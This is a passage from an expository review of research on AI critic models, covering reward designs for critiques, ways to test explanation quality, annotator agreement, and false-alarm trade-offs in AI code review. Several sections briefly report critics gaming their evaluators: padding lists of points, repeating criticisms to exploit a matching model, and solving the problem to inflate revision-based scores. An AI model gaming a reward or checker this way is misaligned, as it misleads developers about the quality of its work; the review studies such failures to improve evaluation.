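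The critic earns 1 + 0.5 · Keypoint-F1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a right verdict, a Keypoint-F1 of 0.67 gives a reward of about 1.33. Good reasons cannot make up for a wrong verdict, because every critique with a right verdict earns at least 1. When all eight verdicts are right, critiques with better reasons still earn more because their Keypoint-F1 is higher.

Li and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. If all eight verdicts are right and half the critiques score 0.8 and half 0.4, the advantages are only +0.1 and −0.1. If half the verdicts are right, with critiques that score 0.6, and the other half are wrong, the advantages are +0.65 and −0.65. Dividing by the standard deviation would have made the advantages +1 and −1 in both cases, so differences in reasons would have counted as much as differences in verdicts.

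If all eight verdicts are wrong, the critic gets one more attempt:

1. The program picks one of the eight critiques at random.
2. The critic sees this critique along with the keypoints and their labels, but not the right verdict, and writes a revision.
3. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the old critique. Otherwise, the group stays as it was and provides no learning signal.

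A successful revision with a Keypoint-F1 of 0.67 has an advantage of about +1.17, and each of the other seven critiques has −0.17. Training then treats the revision as if the critic had written it without help, so the critic can learn to find the missed points unaided. But the program checks only the verdict when it decides whether to accept a revision, so a critic that switches its choice for a poor reason still receives a reward of at least 1.

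### Where the keypoints come from

Of the 60,000 comparisons in the training data, 12,000 come from HelpSteer3 and include human reasons, while the other 48,000 have only a preferred answer. Qwen3.7-Max converted the human reasons into lists of keypoints, and the generator then learned to write similar lists from the question and answers alone. Qwen3.7-Max also provided example labels for training the verifier.

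The generator keeps learning while the critic trains, but the verifier stays fixed. On the 48,000 comparisons without reasons, the generator gets a higher reward if critiques with correct verdicts score higher under its keypoints than critiques with wrong ones. On the other 12,000, its keypoints should also rank critiques that share a verdict in the same order as the human-based keypoints do.

For four-fifths of the data, only the preferred answer guides the generator's further learning. A keypoint can separate right verdicts from wrong ones without being the reason people had in mind. For example, if the better answer is usually the more thorough one, a keypoint about thoroughness might lead to the right verdict even where people cared about a factual error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this training doesn't guarantee agreement with people on new kinds of data.

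### What EnGRICH achieved

The researchers trained two critics, based on Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, and removed parts of the method one at a time. GPT-5.5 compared the critiques with human reasons on held-out HelpSteer3 data. In this table, agreement is the average F1 between the critic's points and people's, out of 100, and covers only the comparisons that all the critics being compared judged correctly. The figure for flawed reasons is the share of each critic's correct verdicts that came with flawed reasons.

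| Version | Qwen: agreement | Qwen: flawed reasons | Gemma: agreement | Gemma: flawed reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 18.2 | 28.1% | 19.4 | 17.1% |
| No guided revision | 17.3 | 30.5% | 18.2 | 19.9% |
| Reasons used on only the 12,000 | 16.4 | 32.7% | 17.4 | 22.1% |
| Generator frozen after initial training | 15.7 | 33.9% | 16.4 | 23.0% |
| No reward for reasons | 14.5 | 34.2% | 15.0 | 25.8% |

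Keypoint-F1 made the largest difference to the critiques. Guided revision helped less, which makes sense because it applies only when every attempt fails.

The finished Gemma critic's core arguments agreed well enough with people's in 83% of its right verdicts, but its full list of points had an average agreement of only 19 out of 100. The critic seems to find the main reason for a preference much more reliably than the other points people raise. That may be enough for choosing an answer, but a flaw annotator also has to find the smaller flaws.

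The full method also gave the most accurate verdicts, averaging 70.3% over seven benchmarks with Gemma, against 67.4% for training on verdicts alone. With Qwen, the averages were 69.2% and 65.9%. This gain depended heavily on the generator continuing to learn. With the generator frozen, Gemma's average was 66.7%, slightly below verdict-only training.

Li and colleagues also trained critics with the two earlier methods that use human reasons directly. RM-NLHF averaged 66.3% with Qwen and 67.2% with Gemma, about the same as verdict-only training. The method of Wang, Liu and colleagues did slightly worse, but its training used only the 12,000 comparisons with reasons. The large gains in the original papers may therefore depend on their models, data or length of training.

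Finally, the researchers used the Gemma critics to train a 4-billion-parameter policy. A critic compared eight answers to each question in a tournament, and the policy received a higher reward for answers that ranked higher.

| Critic used to train the policy | Instruction following (IFEval) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2) | Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
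| Verdicts only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The EnGRICH critic was the only trained critic that improved instruction following; the others slightly harmed it. The tournament uses only the critics' verdicts, so these results show that learning from reasons produced a more useful judge, but not that its explanations would help a human reader.

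### Costly and incomplete reasons

Good written reasons are expensive, but the methods need them for only part of the data. Both the verdicts and the critiques improved as Li and colleagues increased the number of examples with reasons from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that developers often ask annotators for reasons anyway, to encourage careful choices, and that listing the reasons separately adds little work.

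Models could write the reasons more cheaply than people, as Gemini 3 Pro did for much of R-Align's data. Wang, Liu and colleagues are doubtful, because even the strongest models they tested recovered only about 40% of people's reasons. Gemini had an advantage because it was given the answer people preferred, but its justifications could be plausible and still differ from people's actual reasons.

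Human reasons also have gaps and errors. In the advertisement example, people treated the "count limit 100" as a character limit, but the user never said whether it meant characters or words. A critic that reads it as a word limit would find no violation and lose credit for a reasonable interpretation.

In another example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, a user insists that Margaret Thatcher hypnotised a minister. One human reason for faulting the first answer is that it doesn't directly refute this. But the answer explains that the minister's supposed remark about being "mesmerized" was a metaphor, not a claim of hypnosis, so training on that reason would reward a doubtful criticism.

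The researchers removed some disagreements between annotators before calculating scores. The program that extracted the annotators' points ignored statements on which they contradicted each other. In the creative-writing collection, the researchers dropped every example on which annotators disagreed, leaving 207 of 350. This makes the labels more reliable but excludes the disputed cases in which a critic's explanation might be most useful.

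### Valid findings that nobody wrote down

A critic may notice a real flaw that the annotators missed. The four rewards treat such a finding differently, and most of them can't distinguish it from a false alarm:

| Method | An extra flaw that is real | An extra flaw that is invented |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency | Costs reward only if the critic ranks it above a matching reason | The same |
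| RM-NLHF | Lowers the F1, and costs the bonus if the F1 falls to 0.5 or below | The same |
| R-Align | Costs nothing if the critic also gives the decisive reason | Can cost the whole reward |
| EnGRICH | Has no effect | Has no effect unless it contradicts a keypoint |

Only R-Align instructs the matching model to reject invented reasons. RM-NLHF's scoring can be particularly harsh on correct arguments. Under its scoring instructions, which Li and colleagues reprint, a fatal error identified by people is the only human argument that counts. A critic that reports that error and two other core arguments then has a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of exactly 0.5, so it earns no bonus even if all three arguments are correct.

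Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several valid lines of reasoning can lead to the same verdict, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models such as GPT-5 rarely give reasons that don't match the references. However, Gemini wrote those references, so the agreement may be partly because strong models reason alike. It doesn't show that the method would accept an unusual but valid criticism from a person or a specialised critic.

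A developer could address both kinds of extra claim by sending every unmatched flaw to a meta-verifier, but none of these four methods does this.

### When a model does the matching

All four methods rely on a language model to decide whether two differently worded reasons mean the same thing, and critics learn to exploit its mistakes. When Wang, Wang and colleagues used recall in place of F1, the critic listed too many points, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. With F1, long training led it to repeat the same criticism. The researchers then had the matching model check for repetition first and score repetitive critiques 0.

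Matching a critique to a reference explanation is easier than judging it from scratch, and different models largely agree on the matches. Wang, Liu and colleagues scored the same critics with both Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and the results were almost identical (R² = 0.983). But two models can share the same errors, so comparisons with human judgments are stronger evidence. Lai and colleagues had people check 53 critiques against the reference explanations, and Gemini 3 Pro's decisions had an F1 of 0.90 against theirs. During training, however, they used the cheaper gpt-oss-120b for matching, and they tested its decisions only against Gemini's. Including the 49 critiques that Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled, the human checks cover 102 critiques, all from HelpSteer3.

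## How to tell whether an explanation is good

An explanation could count as good because it is true, because experts would have given it, because it satisfies a careful reader, or because it leads to a better answer. These qualities usually go together, but a critic trained to maximise one can produce explanations that lack the others. Researchers who prefer different training signals often disagree about which quality matters most and how to measure it.

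### What an annotation can get wrong

*Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains an early list of the ways an annotation can fail. Four language models criticised the same answers, and each annotation included a location, a category, a severity, a description of the flaw and a suggested fix. GPT-4 then labelled each annotation as correct or as one of six kinds of failure, which people had weighted from 1 to 5.

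The file-opening function from the beginning can illustrate all six. A correct annotation quotes the line with `startswith`, calls it a severe security flaw, explains that a file in `/safedir_old` would pass the test, and recommends comparing whole directory names after resolving any links. It could go wrong in these ways:

| Failure | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing was wrong | 5 | Objects that the function refuses files outside `/safedir`, which is what the user asked for |
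| Wrong category | 2 | Calls the flaw a problem of readability |
| Wrong severity | 1 | Calls the flaw negligible |
| Wrong description | 4 | Claims that `startswith` ignores capital letters, so `/SafeDir` would pass |
| Harmful fix | 4 | Recommends accepting any path that contains `/safedir`, which would let in `/tmp/safedir` |
| Useless fix | 1 | Recommends logging refused requests, which is sensible but lets the same files through |

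Lan and colleagues add up the weights to get a penalty for the whole critique. The total depends heavily on how many flaws the critique lists. Six real flaws with slightly wrong severities add 6 points, while a single invented flaw adds 5. An empty critique gets no penalty, even if the answer is full of errors, because the list has no category for a missed flaw. It also has no clear category for vague comments such as "This check may be unsafe", which is true of the file function but doesn't identify what the programmer should change.

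### Four tests and their weaknesses

A correct verdict is a poor sign of a good explanation. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had people rate critiques from an existing benchmark that graded critics only on their verdicts. The raters judged 30% of the critiques to be of low quality. Of these, 86% had the right verdict, compared with 79% of the high-quality ones. Researchers therefore use four other tests:

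| Test | What it measures | What it misses | How a critic can score well without being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | Whether a reader finds the critique correct and useful | Errors that the reader can't check | Write confidently and fluently |
| Coverage of reference reasons | Whether the critique makes the points that people made | Valid points that nobody wrote down | List many likely points |
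| Checking by another model | Whether the reported flaws seem real | Unreported flaws, and errors that both models make | Make vague claims, or write at length |
| Gain from revision | Whether a model can use the critique to improve the answer | Which annotation helped, and whether any did | Supply the solution |

**Human rating** is the most direct test, but a single score can hide a serious fault. Gu and colleagues asked people to rate critiques from 0 (bad) to 3 (very good), with no middle option, so that raters had to decide whether each critique was acceptable. An annotation that describes a flaw accurately but suggests a harmful fix might still get a 2, "mostly good". CriticGPT's form has separate questions about missed problems, nitpicks and false alarms, which makes such faults easier to see. Neither form helps if the rater doesn't know enough to notice that a confident claim is false.

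**Coverage** depends on the reference. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' critiques of photographs with comments from an online forum. Such comments are often partial and casual, so a critique can resemble them without being good. The paper concluded that similarity to a reference is a poor proxy for quality, and that a single model's judgment isn't a reliable substitute. The scoring formula can also cause problems. Wang, Wang and colleagues set precision to 0 when the critique makes no points and recall to 0 when the reference has none. If a developer applied these rules to single answers, a critic that correctly reported nothing about a flawless answer would score 0.

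A model that checks critiques can favor longer ones. *MM-CRITIC* (2025) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 scored critiques against a reference whose score was fixed at 8. The reference made the scores more reliable, but GPT-4.1 still tended to give higher scores to longer, more elaborate critiques. A checker that looks only for false claims can instead favor vague critiques, because they contain little that could be false.

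Extra length can be useful, though. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), critics helped a model improve web pages. For the critic trained with the paper's own method, the average score of the revised pages rose from 38.5 with the shortest critiques to 54.0 with the longest. Critics trained with other objectives showed a weaker or less regular pattern. The experiment didn't control the length of the critiques, so pages with more to fix might explain part of the difference.

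**Gain from revision** is hard to increase with style alone, but a critic can increase it by solving the problem itself. Tang, Li and colleagues had the same model write both the critique and the corrected solution, so their test also measures how well the model solves problems. They adjusted the prompt and added a check to catch models that ignored the original solution and started again. Telling a critic to stop at the first error may not prevent it from giving the answer, as Yang, Chen and colleagues found with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

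Gu and colleagues' critic makes a general suggestion, which addresses the underlying misconception and must not reveal the answer, and a specific one, which guides the reviser towards the answer. Showing the reviser only the general suggestion would make it harder for a critic to do well just by solving the problem.

The test also needs a fair comparison, because a second attempt often helps by itself. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) sets a demanding one. If a model writes three answers and revises each twice, the critic picks the best of the nine texts. The same critic also picks the best of nine answers that the model wrote without any critiques. Revision is worthwhile only if the first pick beats both the second pick and the model's single most likely answer.

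Even experts' critiques don't always pass a test of this kind. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), a language model revised answers to 50 questions twice, once with experts' written critiques and once with only votes, when it had to work out for itself what to change. Both sets of revisions scored significantly higher than the original answers, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. The critique-based version had the highest average rating on 22 questions, the vote-based version on 10, and the original on 18. With only 50 questions, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the critiques. But comparing only the critique-based revisions with the originals would have made the critiques seem responsible for the whole improvement.

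### Spoiling good critiques one property at a time

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much different properties of a critique matter by removing them one at a time. A model drafted a video caption, and a trained annotator wrote a critique explaining what was wrong and how to fix it. The model then revised the caption, and the annotator kept improving the critique until the caption was accurate. This produced about 20,000 sets of a draft, a critique and a corrected caption.

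The researchers used language models to spoil the critiques in three ways:

- **Accuracy:** They inserted a false point or replaced a correct detail with a wrong one. "The man is wearing black, not white" might become "The man is wearing blue, not white."
- **Completeness:** They deleted one correction.
- **Constructiveness:** They kept the complaints but removed the fixes, leaving "The man is not wearing white."

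They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each version of the data and tested it on three tasks: writing captions, choosing the better of two captions, and writing critiques. Captions and critiques are scored with BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a human-approved reference, on a scale of 0 to 100. The middle column shows accuracy in choosing the better caption, where guessing would give 50%.

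| Critiques used in training | Captions | Choosing the better caption | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with a second quality check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Human, without the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| One correction deleted | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| One error added | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
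| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |

Making the critiques inaccurate lowered scores the most on all three tasks. A model trained only on captions, with no critiques or preferences, scored 12.0 for captions and 50.9% for choosing between them. One error per critique therefore removed nearly all the benefit of the extra data on those two tasks. The critiques averaged 27 to 63 words, depending on the aspect of the video, so one false detail could be a large part of the text.

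Removing the fixes did the least damage, even though it affected every correction in a critique and the other two changes affected only one. This strengthens the evidence that accuracy matters more than fixes. The difference between accuracy and completeness is less clear because some of the "incomplete" critiques were also inaccurate. When a critique had only one point, the instructions for deleting a correction were to replace the whole critique with a false statement that the caption was accurate. The same could happen when the researchers removed fixes from a critique that contained nothing else.

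The scores for writing critiques are also partly circular because the reference critiques contain fixes. A model trained on critiques without fixes will match the references less well whether or not fixes are useful. The other two tasks largely avoid this problem. But all three tasks measure only how useful critiques are as training data. A person reading a critique might be able to ignore a false detail that a model would learn from in training.

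Cen and colleagues also found that many critiques in older datasets don't explain how to fix the flaw. They estimated the share at 47% for OpenAI's critiques of topic-based summaries, 49% for its critiques of answers about a text, and 90% for a collection on video questions. They used ChatGPT to classify the critiques and checked about 200 examples from each dataset by hand. In one example, an answer gives a cricketer's age when his career took off, and the entire critique is "The answer is incorrect." A critic trained to imitate such data would learn to be vague, and a coverage test that used the data as a reference would reward vague critiques.

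### How far people agree

Coverage tests and many human ratings rely on the assumption that one careful person's opinion is close to the truth. The best evidence on whether it is comes from translation, because researchers there have had several people mark errors in the same texts.

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) collected annotations of 600 English-to-Russian translations. Three professional linguists annotated every translation. The study used two of them as references and scored everyone else, including the third, against each one separately. Assessors had advanced English but no training in translation, and the WMT annotations came from the public evaluation campaign. The last column shows how often each annotator's marks correctly identified the better of two translations.

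| Annotator | Recall | Precision | F1 | Better translation identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5 | 75.3% |
| Assessor, seeing two translations together | 39.3% | 47.1% | 42.8 | 68.0% |
| Assessor, seeing one at a time | 31.8% | 46.4% | 37.7 | 65.0% |
| WMT annotator | 12.3% | 61.9% | 20.6 | 42.7% |
| Three language models combined | 60.3% | 45.8% | 52.1 | 69.3% |

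More than half of the third expert's marks matched nothing in the reference, so counting every unmatched mark as a false alarm would make a professional linguist appear wrong most of the time. Agreement was better on serious errors, where the expert's precision and recall were both 65.3%.

The combined models scored higher than the expert on F1, but they weren't necessarily better annotators. Suppose that every error an expert marks is real, and that two experts each find 45% of the errors independently. A perfect critic scored against one of them would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 45%, so its F1 would be 62. A score of 52 could therefore come from a critic that finds more real errors than an expert does, or from one that reports more of the errors that people commonly mark. The combined models were worse than the expert at identifying the better translation, so F1 alone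 would have overstated their quality.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, found similar limits in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English data. When any overlap between two marked passages counted as a match, the F1 between human annotators was 51 out of 100. The scores fell when the annotators also had to agree on the type or severity of the error:

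| What had to match | Two people | Four models, each against people |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlapping error | 51 | 39–44 |
| Major errors | 45 | 31–43 |
| Minor errors | 33 | 12–17 |
| Mistranslations | 37 | 32–37 |
| Awkward wording | 19 | 1–13 |
| Punctuation | 28 | 2–6 |
| Segments with no error | 10 | 0–15 |

The models came closest to human agreement on mistranslations and major errors and did much worse on minor ones. Better answers contain mostly minor errors, so the models compare worst with people on the errors that developers will increasingly need critics to find. People also disagreed almost completely about which segments had no errors, probably because many segments were several paragraphs long and annotators differed over whether a small imperfection counted as an error.

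Two people who mark the same passage often disagree about its category or severity, so there may not be a single right answer. The low weights that Lan and colleagues gave to "wrong category" and "wrong severity" therefore seem sensible. It is usually easier to settle whether a description is false or a fix is harmful.

With only one annotator, a researcher can't tell a critic's mistakes from the annotator's. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, had one professional in each of nine languages annotate 25 test questions. GPT-5.2 had an average F1 of 55 against these annotations, well ahead of the other models, but its score ranged from 34 to 78 across languages. The model may be better at some languages than others, or some annotators may have marked errors in a way closer to the model's.

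Thellmann and colleagues attribute the disagreements to different boundaries and different ideas of what counts as an error. In one case, an English question had "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation kept the mistake. One reader could mark this as a translation error, while another could consider the translation faithful. An explanation from the critic would show which standard the critic applied, which a score based only on spans can't reflect.

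All three studies compare marked passages and labels, not written explanations. Explanations leave even more room for valid differences, since two people can mark the same words for different reasons. Researchers who report how well a critic's reasons match a person's should therefore also report how well a second person's reasons match the first person's. They should have someone check the critic's unmatched points before calling them wrong.

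### Where the tests agree

Few studies score the same critiques with more than one test. The clearest case of two tests agreeing comes from Li and colleagues, who trained EnGRICH to cover keypoints based on human reasons. Its critiques agreed with human reasons more than the other trained critics' did. When two other models used the critiques to revise answers to mathematics, programming and general questions, EnGRICH's led to the largest improvements. EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as the others, so length doesn't explain the result. Its reward didn't depend on revision, so this is good evidence that covering human reasons can make critiques more useful.

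Cen and colleagues also found agreement between two tests of critiques. They compared the wording of models' critiques with that of human ones, and then had ChatGPT use each critique to revise the caption. Both tests ranked the training methods in the same order. ChatGPT did not see the video, so it had to rely on the critique to find errors. This avoids the problem of a reviser that needs no help, but it also means that a critique must contain the correction to do well. However, the researchers made the test easier for vague critiques by telling ChatGPT that the feedback might be poorly written and asking it to guess the meaning.

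The tests diverged in the work of Lan and colleagues. GPT-4 rated critiques and revised answers from 1 to 10, and for mathematics and code the researchers also measured how often the revised answers were correct:

| Training | Rating of critiques | Rating of revisions | Correct revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.71 | 5.78 | 19.33% |
| Fine-tuning without evaluation criteria | 5.46 | 6.17 | 19.12% |
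| Reinforcement learning | 6.07 | 6.33 | 19.26% |
| Reinforcement learning without the revision filter | 4.84 | 5.99 | 18.79% |

Reinforcement learning improved both ratings but not the share of correct revisions. On mathematics, critique ratings rose by about one point, from 4.64 to 5.70 for solutions in words and from 5.21 to 6.21 for solutions as programs. Lan and colleagues attribute the mismatch to instability in the revision test. But GPT-4 had also labelled the annotations the critic learned from, so training may have taught the critic to write what GPT-4 rates highly.

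The revision filter was meant to correct such errors of judgment. For each pair of critiques, four small models wrote eight revisions based on each critique, and the researchers kept the pair only if the critique that GPT-4 preferred also led to better revisions on average. Requiring these two imperfect tests to agree produced better training data than using GPT-4's preference alone. Without the filter, the model's critiques were rated lower than the fine-tuned model's, although its revisions were still rated higher.

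Yu, Xiang and colleagues reward only the revisions, without rating the critiques directly. A critic trained this way could learn to write critiques that help a model but people find less useful to read.

The most convincing improvements in these studies are on tests the critic wasn't trained to pass. For example, people should check the claims of a critic trained on revisions, while a critic trained on ratings should be tested on whether its critiques lead to better revisions.

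### An experiment to decide between the tests

None of these studies shows which test best predicts whether a critique will help a person, which is the main purpose of an annotation. An experiment could do so as follows:

1. Collect programs and proofs with natural flaws, along with some that have none, and have several experts discuss each one until they agree on a complete list of flaws.
2. Write a correct critique of each answer. Then make versions with one failure each, such as a false alarm, a wrong description, a harmful fix, a missing flaw or a missing fix.
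3. Make other versions that change only the presentation, with more words or a more confident tone, and one that adds the full solution.
4. Score every version with all four tests.
5. Give each version to people who haven't seen the answer before. Ask them to decide whether to accept it and, if not, to correct it.

The best test would have scores that most closely predict how often people make the right decision and the right correction. The altered versions of a critique would show why a test fails. For example, if lengthening a critique raises its score but doesn't help people, the test is rewarding length. If adding the solution raises the score but doesn't help people judge the original answer, the test is rewarding problem-solving.

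As controls, some participants should see no critique, a generic warning, or a specific critique of a different answer. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) uses similar controls to study critiques as training data. The researchers trained three models on the same set of about 10,000 problems, students' answers and corrected answers, changing only the critique, which was relevant, taken from another problem, or a fixed sentence saying that the answer was incorrect. On grade-school mathematics, the three models scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7%, compared with 85.3% for the original model. The problems were too easy to reveal any difference, so an experiment with people would need answers whose flaws they often miss.

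The study would also need many participants. If people made the right decision 70% of the time with one kind of critique and 75% with another, the researchers would need about 1,250 independent decisions for each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To keep the study smaller, they could start by comparing a correct critique with a generic warning. If people did equally well with both, the explanation would be adding little, and a simple verdict might work just as well.

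## How many false alarms are acceptable

A critic can flag only high-confidence flaws and miss many others, or flag everything that looks suspicious and raise more false alarms. Developers who favour recall argue that a missed flaw can do serious harm and that a later check can remove the false alarms. Those who favour precision argue that people stop reading a critic that is often wrong, and so miss its correct annotations too.

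Most of the evidence comes from code review, where companies now run critics on a very large scale. A programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and the critic comments on it before it is merged into the main program.

### What a finding is worth

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. They want each finding to be worth more than it costs the reader, and they define its value as

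value = P(correct) · C_saved − C_check − P(incorrect) · C_false

where C_saved is the cost that a correct finding avoids, C_check is the cost of having a person check it, and C_false is the further damage from a false alarm, such as a needless change or a loss of trust. Setting the value to zero gives the break-even probability:

P(correct) = (C_check + C_false) / (C_saved + C_false)

OpenAI published no figures for these costs, so the following table uses invented ones, in minutes of a programmer's time:

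| Finding | C_saved | C_check | C_false | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security hole | 600 | 10 | 20 | 5% |
| Confusing variable name in shared code | 5 | 2 | 20 | 88% |
| Typo in a private notebook | 1 | 2 | 20 | None |

If the critic is 50% sure of the security hole, reporting it is worth 0.5 · 600 − 10 − 0.5 · 20 = 280 minutes. At the same confidence, the remark about the variable name is worth −9.5 minutes. The typo is never worth reporting, because even a correct report takes more time to check than it saves.

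The formula therefore doesn't favour precision in general, since it makes severe bugs worth reporting even when about 19 of 20 reports will be false. But it treats each finding separately, and someone who has just checked 19 false alarms may not read the twentieth report. C_false has to include the value of the later findings that the reader will ignore as a result. That value is hard to estimate, and much of the disagreement is about how large it is.

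### The case for precision

Suppose one critic finds 80% of severe bugs, but programmers read only 30% of its comments. Another finds 50%, and programmers read 90% of its comments. If programmers are equally likely to read any of a given critic's comments, the first critic alerts them to 24% of the bugs and the second to 45%. Trębacz and colleagues accepted "modestly reduced recall" for this reason. GitHub made a similar choice for its Copilot reviewer. *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* states that "silence is better than noise" and that the reviewer makes no comment in 29% of reviews.

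Some evidence suggests that people do stop reading. According to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), engineers at the software company Datadog often ignored earlier review tools because their suggestions were shallow or noisy. A more extreme case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The project paid outsiders for reports of security flaws, but according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), it ended the payments permanently after AI-generated reports pushed the share confirmed as real flaws below 5%. But those reports came from strangers hoping for payment, so they were probably worse than the output of a critic that a team had chosen.

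Checking a comment can also take much longer than writing it. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) described several Codex comments that seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed they were right. If checking the security hole in the table took 60 minutes instead of 10, the break-even probability would rise from 5% to 13%.

Asking a critic to explain flaws may produce more false alarms. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six models judged whether programs were correct. They rejected 10.6% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, 14.0% when they also had to explain it, and 16.0% when they had to explain it and propose a fix. They accepted about 1% of faulty programs either way, so the longer output barely improved recall. Many of the supposedly correct programs they rejected had defects, so the true rates are lower. But across 2,082 pairs of verdicts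 on correct programs, the false alarm rate still rose from 3.7% to 5.9%.

### The case for recall

A critic that withholds a doubtful finding leaves nothing for a later check to work on. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured what critics miss. They collected 1,000 pull requests from public projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. In about half of the cases, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change was merged. In the rest, it had escaped review. Each critic ranked its findings by severity, and the table shows how often the known bug was among them:

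| Findings counted | Caught in review: Opus 5 | Caught in review: Opus 4.8 | Escaped review: Opus 5 | Escaped review: Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48.3% | 45.6% | 36.2% | 32.0% |
| First three | 71.2% | 65.9% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| First five | 79.6% | 70.0% | 64.2% | 46.6% |
| First ten | 86.0% | 71.5% | 68.6% | 47.8% |

Claude Opus 5 was the best of the ten models tested, but its first finding was only slightly better than its predecessor Opus 4.8's. Most of its lead came from findings further down the list. It reported about six findings per pull request, compared with about three for Opus 4.8.

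The standard instructions told the critics to report only important findings. When the researchers encouraged thoroughness instead, performance improved by up to 5.8% and computing costs rose by about 10%. They recommend asking for more findings and then ranking them, so readers can stop after the first few. However, the benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms, so it can't show whether the extra findings were worth reading.

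Several companies have the critic search widely and then filter the results. An early version of Cursor's reviewer, which Kaplan describes in *Building a better Bugbot*, read each change eight times, with its parts in a different order each time. It dropped any bug that only one reading had found and sent the rest to a validator model. A later version could explore the code freely but was too cautious, so the developers told it to flag anything suspicious. Across 40 experiments, including these changes, the average number of bugs reported per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7, and the share that programmers fixed rose from 52% to over 70%. The reviewer itself had improved, so reporting more bugs did not make the average report less useful.

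Filters also discard real flaws. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) presents a reviewer with a separate module that removes comments the code contradicts. Versions of this reviewer had a precision of 25% to 38% and a recall of 12% to 20%. Some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a lower precision, 7% to 8%, but a higher recall, 23% to 29%. The systems differ in other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole gap. *ConceptRM* (2026), which presents another filter for review comments, treats blocking a good comment as much worse than letting a poor one through.

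Adding more checkers also doesn't guarantee that a false alarm will be caught. In one case from *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular security flaw, but a single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

### What figures from deployed critics can show

Trębacz and colleagues report that the Codex reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. The author changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

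These figures are good evidence that programmers find the reviewer useful, but a code change doesn't prove the comment was correct. An author may accept a harmless suggestion just to finish the review sooner, or ignore a real flaw that isn't urgent. The positive reactions come only from people who chose to react. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer is less accurate on Codex's code, or that people pay less attention to comments on code they didn't write.

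Newer counts show how much the result depends on the method. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted a comment if someone had marked its discussion as resolved. *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* (Zhao) used a language model to judge whether the author had addressed each comment before merging. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) also used a model, to match comments to later changes or replies, but left out pull requests that people had ignored after the review.

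| Reviewer | Cynthia and colleagues | Zhao | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 54.8% | 45.1% | 66.1% |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.6% |
| Copilot | 72.9% | 46.7% | Not in the top five |

Copilot leads in the first count and is far behind Cursor in the second, which Cursor itself published. Zhao counts comments that programmers didn't act on as false alarms, but this is often wrong. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a programmer had replied. Only 67 of the comments (14%) were incorrect. In 114 cases, the programmer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved, and in 112 the programmer had written the code that way on purpose. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* that 28.7% of a sample of unadopted AI suggestions were incorrect, and that programmers had fixed the problem differently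 in another 24.0%. Both samples exclude comments that nobody answered, so the overall share of false alarms could be higher or lower.

As a more direct check, Zhang and colleagues had experts assess 150 comments without seeing how the programmers had responded. The experts judged that 60.7% of the comments identified real issues. Tools whose comments the experts rated as more accurate also tended to have higher precision by the automatic count (rank correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools). Programmers' actions therefore seem useful for comparing critics, but less useful for estimating how many of a critic's comments are false.

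Low reported error rates need similar care. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) states that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. That figure excludes any false alarms that engineers ignored without marking.

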